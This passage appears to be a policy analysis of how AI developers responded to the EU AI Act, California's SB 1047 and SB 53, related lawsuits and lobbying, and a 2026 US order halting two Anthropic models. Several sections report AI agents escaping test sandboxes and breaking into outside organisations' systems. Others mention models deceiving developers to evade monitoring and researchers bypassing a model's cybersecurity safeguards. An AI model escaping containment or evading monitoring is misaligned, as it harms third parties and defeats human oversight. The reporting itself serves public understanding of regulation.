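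The AI Act's duties for a general-purpose model do not depend on whether the customer is a business or an individual, so they poorly explain why European businesses got access before individuals, as also happened with Claude 3 Opus. Computing power was another constraint. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI cited better efficiency when it extended Dots to a cheaper plan. A shortage of computing power could lead a company to serve its home market first, but it does not by itself explain why businesses came before individuals within Europe.

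The waits for both agents are similar to those for products launched before the AI Act's model rules applied.

| Product | First release | Reached individual users in the EU | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus on the web | March 2024 | May 2024 | 71 days |
| Apple's first AI features on iPhones | October 2024 | April 2025 | About 5 months |
| Sora | December 2024 | February 2025 | 81 days |
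| Muse | September 2026 | December 2026 | 90 days |
| Dots | September 2026 | December 2026 | 64 days |

Anthropic's agent, Claude Duet, had not reached European consumers by 3 December, according to *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic had released it as a research preview only six weeks earlier, so its absence was not yet unusual.

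## The EU AI Act: lobbying, refusal to sign and first enforcement

Developers responded to the AI Act by lobbying over the draft, arguing about the voluntary code that explains how to comply, and in some cases asking for a delay. They have rarely withheld models. Since August 2026, when the European Commission gained the power to fine them, there has been little open resistance. OpenAI and Anthropic have answered the Commission's questions about AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems, and may soon face formal investigations.

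### What the Act requires

The Commission's first proposal covered only applications of AI. Lawmakers added the underlying models after ChatGPT's success, according to *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The Act calls these general-purpose AI models, meaning they can do many kinds of task and other companies can build them into their own products.

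According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally falls into this group if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. Its developer must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU.

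The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", which roughly means that it could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, then test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A developer can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is not among the most capable, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold.

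These duties began on 2 August 2025 for new models, while models already on the market have until 2 August 2027. The Commission could not impose fines until 2 August 2026, so a company that neglected its duties in the first year risked little in the short term. The Act does not require developers to get approval before launching a model, unlike California's permit system for self-driving cars.

### Altman's threat to leave

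On 24 May 2023, less than a month after ChatGPT returned to Italy, Sam Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the Act but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. He worried that the draft might class ChatGPT and GPT-4 as high-risk systems, a category with much heavier duties. Thierry Breton, then the EU's internal market commissioner, replied that there was no point in attempting blackmail. On 26 May, Altman wrote on Twitter that OpenAI had no plans to leave.

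Hirschman's account of capital in large countries would predict this outcome. OpenAI had just spent four weeks negotiating its return to one EU country, Italy, so a threat to leave the whole EU was hard to believe.

OpenAI had already made its case to officials in private, according to documents that TIME obtained from the Commission through freedom of information requests and published in June 2023. In a paper sent in September 2022, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although customers could use it in high-risk ways. It also opposed an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if it generated text or images that people could mistake for human work.

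The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose AI as inherently high-risk, and the final law of 2024 gives these models a separate chapter with lighter duties. OpenAI therefore got most of what it is known to have asked for, though it is hard to say how much its lobbying contributed, because Google and Microsoft had made similar arguments. Late in 2023, the governments of France, Germany and Italy went further and proposed that developers of general-purpose models regulate themselves through codes of conduct, but lawmakers kept the duties binding. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* says the rules for these models nearly prevented the whole law from passing, because of fears that they would harm European developers such as France's Mistral.

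OpenAI's argument had merit, because the same model can write a birthday poem or rank job applicants, and a company using it to rank applicants knows far more about the risks of that use than OpenAI does. But that company cannot inspect the training data or fix a dangerous ability in the model, so rules that applied only to uses would have left some risks with nobody able to reduce them.

### Who signed the code of practice

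The Commission published the code of practice for these models on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had drafted it. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security; the last applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign has to show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way.

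OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code of practice. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It called the copyright provisions an overreach and said other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation. Google signed despite similar complaints about copyright and trade secrets.

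The law firm Slaughter and May agrees with Meta that the codes written under the Act appear to go further than the law in many areas, including copyright. It also points out that signing does not protect a company from enforcement, because under the code's terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A developer could therefore accept extra obligations and still be fined.

The Commission replies that nobody has to sign. A code also has to be more detailed than the law to be useful, since the Act's copyright duty is little more than an instruction to have a policy. In return for signatures, the AI Office undertook to treat companies that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith during the first year, and the Commission must take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

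Meta gave up these advantages and had to justify its own approach, but it did not refuse to obey the Act. Its refusal to sign was what Hirschman calls voice, and it carried no direct penalty. xAI's choice is more informative because it accepted the chapter on catastrophic risks but rejected the other two, on disclosure and copyright. That choice is consistent with its lawsuit against California's training-data law.

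### The campaign for a delay

In early July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years. They wanted the pause to cover both general-purpose models and high-risk systems, which are mostly AI tools for sensitive purposes such as hiring, credit and policing. A trade group whose members include Google and Meta had also called for a pause. Mistral signed the code within weeks of asking for the pause, so a company can lobby against a rule while preparing to follow it.

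Regnier replied for the Commission that there would be no pause. In September, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, still opposed a delay, according to MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*. But in November the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems because, it said, the technical standards companies needed to comply were late. It wanted the rules to begin once the standards were ready, or by a final deadline if they were not.

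The resulting law, known as the AI omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original high-risk deadline. It is separate from the proposed changes to data protection law in the same package. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that lawmakers set fixed dates for the high-risk rules instead of tying them to standards. Those dates gave companies the longest delay the Commission had proposed for high-risk systems.

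| Rules | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for new general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine developers of those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

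The campaign therefore won no delay for frontier models. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the omnibus expanded the AI Office's enforcement role. The office now supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own model, as well as the model itself.

The strongest argument for delay was that companies could not follow standards that did not exist. It applied to high-risk systems, for which Slaughter and May say the standards were still missing in 2026, but was much weaker for general-purpose models, whose developers had a code in July 2025 and then a year without fines. This could explain why the Commission conceded a delay for high-risk systems but not for general-purpose models. By the summer of 2026, after the break-ins by AI agents, a pause for frontier models would also have been harder to defend.

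### The first information requests

The AI Office first used its new powers in the last week of August 2026, when it sent requests for information to AI developers. Virkkunen described the requests in Euractiv's interview *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August. Some reports date them to 1 September, but that was when the Commission publicly confirmed how many there were.

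More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received questions about copyright (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). A smaller group of leading developers, which the Commission did not name, received questions about safety. Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some developers because it had been in close contact with them for months.

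The safety questions covered how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model's use after release. In a speech on 9 October, Virkkunen said the Commission had also asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*).

The copyright questions give more evidence of how developers behaved in the year without fines. The Commission sent them to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal enquiries. Euractiv had previously found that many developers gave only brief information or none. Some of the companies questioned may have had an excuse, since models released before August 2025 do not have to comply until 2027. The Commission has not said whether the companies include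 any of the largest developers. Even so, more than 30 companies had left the Commission without information it wanted for up to a year and had not been fined for it.

The companies now have more reason to answer. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as preliminary to a possible investigation. If a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine.

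### OpenAI's and Anthropic's escaped agents

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests that should have kept them away from real systems. The Commission was discussing the incidents with both companies by 31 July, two days before its enforcement powers began, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

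Both companies first gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had since changed its safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

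OpenAI and Anthropic replied, but neither reply is public. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could begin that month or in January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the answers.

The companies' conduct resembles OpenAI's in Italy in 2023, when it offered to meet the regulator within days. But the AI Office found that the voluntary documents lacked information it needed, and outsiders cannot tell whether the formal replies were more complete. Both companies had signed the code but still became the first developers to face reported plans for formal cases.

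### Whether the Act covers models in testing

Lawyers have questioned whether the Act applies to these incidents, because both happened during testing. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before they put them on the market. On this reading, a developer has no duties under the Act for an unreleased model, even if it attacks someone else's computers.

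The exemption has a sensible purpose. Developers need to find out whether a model can hack before they release it, and they learn most by letting it try. If disclosing a failed test leads to a fine, companies may test or disclose less.

However, other parts of the Act clearly concern the period before release. *Article 55*, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from "the development" of a model, as well as from its sale and use. That phrase would have little effect if everything before launch were exempt. The duty to notify the Commission also starts when a developer knows that a model will pass the threshold, which may be well before release.

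The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds that a model can count as being on the market if its developer uses it in its own systems. An exception for purely internal uses does not cover models with systemic risk. This would help the Commission only if OpenAI or Anthropic was already using the models for real work, because testing a model does not put it into service.

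These provisions can be reconciled if the duties attach to a model once it is released and then cover how the developer managed its risks beforehand. On this reading, the law would cover the models involved in the incidents only if they later went on sale in the EU. The Commission could also treat the incidents as evidence about the companies' released models, since the same staff and procedures may be responsible for both. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

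The exemption is also harder to justify when a test harms outsiders, who never agreed to take part. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding answer. Neither company is publicly known to have disputed the Commission's authority, whereas Clearview disputed the authority of its regulators.

### The fine and the power to withdraw a model

*Article 101* of the Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion in that year, the maximum is $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times the most that SB 53 allows for one violation. Using the preceding year's turnover favours fast-growing companies. A company with a turnover of $50 billion this year but $15 billion last year would face a maximum of $450 million.

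The Commission can also fine a company for giving incomplete or misleading answers, or for refusing to let it evaluate a model, even if the model breaks no rule. "A US address does not put a lab outside the EU regulator’s reach," the lawyer Elisabetta Righini told The Next Web. Cruise's incomplete account of its San Francisco crash shows how much such answers can hurt a company.

Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and hear its response. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A contested case could easily last years, as OpenAI's did in Italy.

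Article 93 gives the Commission a potentially stronger remedy. The Commission may request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A developer can avoid this by offering commitments to reduce the risk, which the Commission can make binding. This procedure could allow a bargain like the one that brought ChatGPT back to Italy.

The sanction for ignoring such a request is again a fine of up to 3% of turnover. Suppose the company with $50 billion in turnover earns $10 billion of it a year from the EU, and that withdrawing its main model would end those sales. The maximum fine, $1.5 billion, equals about eight weeks of those sales, so a company that expected a longer withdrawal might do better to refuse and pay. The company would lose less in profit than in revenue, so refusal would look less attractive if the comparison used profit.

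This calculation leaves out the other losses, L, which could be large. European banks and public bodies might stop using a model that the Commission had asked its developer to withdraw. If the company still refused, the Commission could presumably fine it again, as France did with Clearview. Clearview had no European customers to lose, but a large developer would, so it would probably negotiate instead of refusing. But the Commission's power works more slowly than the one California's DMV used against Uber.

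### The burden on developers and the limits of enforcement

The industry generally complains that the Act slows innovation and makes companies spend money on lawyers that they could have spent on engineers. Bertuzzi expects that the Act may delay the European release of some of the most advanced models by a few weeks, but suggests the wait might be worth it if people can trust those models more. GovAI found no strong evidence of such delays up to May 2026.

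The Act's rules on marking AI-generated content apply to systems such as chatbots. Anthropic announced a text-marking technique that slightly changes which words its models choose. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that many users were angry, though Anthropic says people cannot notice the difference. Slaughter and May gives Anthropic as an example of a company changing its products worldwide to meet European rules, which would mean that the drawbacks also affect people outside Europe. The Commission has since exempted very short texts.

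Slaughter and May also criticise the training threshold. When a small model is trained on a larger one's answers, the Commission's guidelines do not count the larger model's computation towards the small one's total. A dangerous specialised model, such as one for biological research, may not be a general-purpose model. The Commission itself calls computation "an imperfect proxy". It can add models below the threshold, which would cover small models trained this way if it notices them in time, but not specialised models that fall outside the general-purpose category.

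The AI Office is also short of staff. It has a scientific panel of 60 outside experts, but much of its information comes from the companies. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, campaigners and researchers urged the EU to develop ways to check developers' claims about computation and test results. Before August 2026, the office could not compel developers to give it access to a model. The EU spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos before the company agreed in June to share it, according to The Next Web.

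The US government may be a bigger obstacle to enforcing the AI Act than any developer. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google $1 billion under the Digital Markets Act, and President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi that the administration might see enforcement of the AI Act as another attack on American business. If that makes the Commission hesitate, every American developer is less likely to be fined, including those that have not lobbied for protection. Altman's 2023 threat to leave did the EU no harm, but tariffs would hurt European exporters that have no connection with AI.

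Neither fines nor withdrawal would work well against a model that anyone can download. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) points out that DeepSeek's models remained freely available after Italy acted against its app, because people can keep sharing the files whatever the developer does. The think tank proposes duties for the websites that distribute such models, including Hugging Face. Regulators could enforce these duties against the companies that run the sites, but copies would still spread through other channels.

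## California's AI laws: opposition, lawsuits and compliance

OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, so California can enforce its laws against them far more easily than the EU can. But the state has struggled to pass a strict law. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a bill that would have banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models, and the governor vetoed it. A much lighter law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. By early December no enforcement case under it was publicly known, although a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of violating it.

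### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill, *SB 53* (2025), a developer would have needed safeguards against theft and the ability to shut the model down completely before training it. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack costing at least $500 million. It could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk remained. LegiPlex's digest of the bill also lists a requirement to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026.

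The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose model killed or injured people, damaged property or posed an imminent risk to public safety. The maximum penalty would have been 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for a repeat offence. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the penalty for a first offence could have reached $100 million.

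The shutdown rule worried companies such as Meta that let anyone download their models, because a developer cannot switch off a copy on someone else's computer. Wiener limited the rule to copies under the developer's control. Meta still objected that it could be liable for what other people did with its models after modifying them.

### The letters and the veto

On 21 August 2024, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Kwon wanted the federal government to set the rules instead. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and other investors also opposed the bill, as did eight of California's members of Congress. Pho (2026) notes in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that it was unusual for members of Congress to intervene in a state bill.

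In a letter that July, Anthropic proposed amending the bill so that the state would punish developers mainly for harm that had occurred, rather than for inadequate precautions, and would drop a planned new agency. Wiener accepted much of this in August. He removed the agency, kept only a smaller board, and restricted penalties where no harm had yet occurred. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain.

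Elon Musk, who owned xAI, supported the bill, as did the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In September more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies, including companies that opposed the bill, signed a letter supporting it.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. But the law he signed a year later has the same training threshold as SB 1047, and its main duties apply only to the largest developers. The new law changed the burden on developers far more than the choice of models, so the burden was probably his more important objection.

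Kwon's prediction that people would leave the state was never directly tested. Wiener replied that the bill would cover any developer doing business in California, wherever its offices were. Uber could escape California's permit rule by moving its cars to Arizona, but to escape the bill, an AI company would also have had to give up its Californian customers.

OpenAI and Anthropic both stayed in California after SB 53 passed. In October 2025, a month after Newsom signed it, OpenAI promised the attorney general, Rob Bonta, that it would remain in the state. The promise was part of an agreement that allowed OpenAI to restructure its business, so the company had a reason to stay unrelated to SB 53. A stricter law might have had a different effect, but the threat to leave looks weak when the law applies to sales in the state, because a company that moved would still have to comply to sell there.

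### What remained in SB 53

Under SB 53, a large developer's safety framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The developer must follow its framework and publish a report with each new model. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

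| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | No release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | No ban, but the developer publishes a summary of its risk assessment |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down fully | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | No requirement |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
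| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for a repeat offence | $1 million per violation |
| Computing providers | Must check customers who could train a covered model | No requirement |

Legislators weakened SB 53 before it passed. According to the Assembly committee, they responded to opponents' concerns by removing audits that would have started in 2030, lowering the maximum penalty from $10 million, and keeping assessments of internal use confidential. They also limited some categories of reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm.

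Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments also restricted who qualified for whistleblower protection. The final law protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, and leaves out contractors. An engineer on another team who discovers a danger might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would still protect that engineer for reporting a breach of the law, but a model can be dangerous even if its developer hasn't broken any law.

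Anthropic was the only frontier developer that the committee listed as a supporter. It had been uncertain about SB 1047 but endorsed SB 53 before the legislature's final vote. OpenAI took longer to change its position. In August 2025 its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, sent Newsom a letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (2025). Lehane asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. In a version on its website, OpenAI warned against a "CEQA for AI innovation", a reference to the environmental review law that critics blame for California's housing shortage.

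The request was reasonable where two rules required the same work, and SB 53 partly meets it. The Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal rule in place of the state's incident-reporting rule if the federal rule is at least as strict. After Newsom signed the law, OpenAI welcomed this option, and Meta called the law a positive step. SB 53 did not include the audits, shutdown rule or release ban proposed in SB 1047.

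### The first year of compliance

In December 2025, Anthropic published a framework written for SB 53. OpenAI already had its Preparedness Framework, an internal system for classifying models by risk. Developers can easily satisfy the duty to publish because, as the Assembly committee explains, SB 53 sets no particular standard for what the framework must contain.

SB 53 also lets developers change their frameworks, including by weakening them, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a 2026 assessment by the Future of Life Institute, which found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development at certain danger levels.

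The most detailed allegation of a breach came in February 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model that OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI's framework required safeguards at that level against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety work, and that the company had not put them in place.

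OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only if a model could also operate independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not do. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called its wording "ambiguous" and conceded that it had no definitive test for this ability. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that sponsored SB 53, did not find the wording ambiguous.

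If OpenAI had always intended this reading, it could easily have clarified the text before the release. If it adopted the reading only when the model was ready, it broke its own rule. Outsiders cannot tell which happened. The dispute also shows a weakness in making companies' own promises binding, since it is harder to catch a developer breaking a vague framework than a precise one.

Bonta's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In September 2026 he said his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Rob Bonta* (Cheng, 2026). His known action against an AI developer concerned a different matter, sexual images that Grok had made of people without their consent. He sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter over the images in January and confirmed an investigation in February, according to The Criterion AI, which cites Reuters.

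### The incident that the law missed

OpenAI did not have to tell California when its models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. SB 53 requires a report if a loss of control causes death or injury, or if a catastrophic risk results in harm. It also requires one if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, except in a test designed to produce that behaviour. KQED concluded that the law excluded the kind of test OpenAI was running.

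That conclusion is debatable, because OpenAI had told the models to hack but not to leave the test environment. However, this category also requires evidence of a materially greater catastrophic risk, and Pho reported that the state said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold. SB 1047 would have been more likely to cover it, because it counted a model acting on its own in a way that raised the risk of critical harm as an incident.

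In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). This is a real change from OpenAI's 2025 position, though the proposal closely matches an incident that had already embarrassed the company. The requirement would apply to its rivals as well.

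OpenAI then went further and backed four California bills, including one on independent safety assessments and another on standards for AI auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. Legislators had dropped outside checks of this kind, among other requirements, from SB 53 a year earlier.

### What outsiders can verify

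*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, describes the logic of SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check the companies' claims. The report recommends that California strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

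Anyone can check whether a developer has published a framework, whether a new model came with a report and whether the two are consistent. But developers may redact trade secrets and security details. The public cannot see incident reports or the summaries of risks from internal use, and the law does not require an outside audit of the tests behind the published results. The state's first annual summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are due by January 2027, but they will be anonymous and combine several companies' reports, so readers will not learn which developer had a problem.

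The Carnegie report discloses that several contributors have since changed jobs. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also helped lead the working group behind SB 53, is now at Anthropic, and an adviser, Dean Ball, is at OpenAI. Another contributor works for the state office that receives the incident reports. These moves suggest that the state and the companies are drawing on the same small group of experts, though they do not discredit the recommendations.

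### xAI's lawsuit over training data

AB 2013, which Newsom signed in September 2024, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The summary must address twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). xAI sued Bonta on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, and asked a federal court in California to block it.

xAI argued that its choice of datasets was valuable because competitors did not know it, and that forced disclosure would take its property without compensation. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. Unlike SB 53, AB 2013 does not let developers redact trade secrets. xAI also argued that the law was too vague.

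xAI argued on free-speech grounds that the state was forcing it to speak about a subject the state had chosen. US courts may apply strict scrutiny to such a rule. Few laws survive strict scrutiny because the state must prove a compelling need and use the narrowest means. California argued that the law regulated only commercial speech, which faces a more lenient test.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026. He accepted that details of training data could in principle be trade secrets, but found that xAI had not shown what was distinctive about its own. He applied the more lenient test to xAI's free speech claim, though PPC Land thought that claim came closest to succeeding. The ruling was preliminary, so xAI could still win the case.

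xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. Bonta answered that the summaries help consumers choose between products, which he called "classic commercial speech" (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)). The court heard the appeal on 18 November and had published no decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

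One weakness in the state's argument is that few people choose a chatbot by its training data. The people most interested in the summaries may be artists and writers looking for evidence that a developer used their work. Popular AI explains that a summary can give an illustrator a data source and a collection period to investigate, though not a list of individual works. The risk of a copyright case, which could cost far more than the law's small penalties, may also explain why xAI sued. A broad ruling for xAI on appeal would also help other developers challenge the publication duties in SB 53.

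### Federal override and the 2026 elections

A company can also avoid a state law if Congress overrides it. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the ban, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them.

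Supporters of an override turned to elections in August 2025, when they launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The network supports light regulation and a single national rulebook. NOTUS reported that it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 by its own count, which included nonprofit groups. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, had each given $25 million by November 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among the largest donors.

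A rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic. Amodei gave it $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not go towards elections. By late June, groups favouring regulation had spent nearly $28 million, compared with $22 million by their opponents, according to figures in Fortune (2026).

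The two sides' most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, a frontier AI law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to oppose him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats over the election cycle, Stan reports. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge. Leading the Future spent more on South Carolina's Senate election than on any other such race, putting $4.8 million behind the Republican Darline Graham, who lost. Most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races also lost.

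These results are poor evidence of what the money achieved. Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), so many of the Republicans might have lost anyway. Political groups can also inflate their win rates by giving to candidates who are already certain to win (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*).

The spending also did not stop other states from legislating. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have now enacted frontier AI laws with safety frameworks and incident reports similar to California's. Leading the Future was still seeking a federal override after the November election, with just over $20 million left.

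## The US order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the request to delay GPT-5.6

The Trump administration had told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but in June 2026 it went further than any state had by halting two frontier models already in use. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone. The company objected publicly and negotiated, and Fable 5 was back on 1 July. While Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI agreed to delay the general release of its new model, GPT-5.6, at the administration's request.

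### From launch to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. It therefore limited access to trusted organisations that would use the model for defence. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, reported that about 200 firms had access to Mythos in early June through this programme, Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was the version for the general public. Its filters redirected requests on subjects such as hacking and biology to another model, Claude Opus 4.8.

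Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. A source close to the company, cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), said Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards and reported it to Anthropic.

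The news reached the government through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On 11 June he brought it up during a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, adding that he was concerned about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models.

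| Date in 2026 | What the government did | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Raised no objection to the launch, according to a source close to Anthropic | Released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners |
| 12 June | Demanded a shutdown by phone, then sent a binding order | Kept the models running until the order arrived, then switched them off |
| 26 June | Cleared Mythos 5 for more than 100 US companies and federal agencies | Began to restore their access |
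| 30 June | Withdrew the controls | Announced a new filter and closer work with the government, and restored Fable 5 the next day |

Accounts of 12 June differ on how much the government explained. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the administration, said it had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. Sacks said Amodei refused and the government reluctantly imposed the controls (Fortune, 2026). An Anthropic source told Axios that officials called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and cited a national security threat without details. In both accounts, officials asked for a shutdown and Anthropic kept the models running.

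Anthropic changed course when the request became an order. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before exporting the models to any country or releasing them to any foreign person anywhere. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Users had lost access by about 10 p.m., whereas California had needed a week to get Uber's cars off the road.

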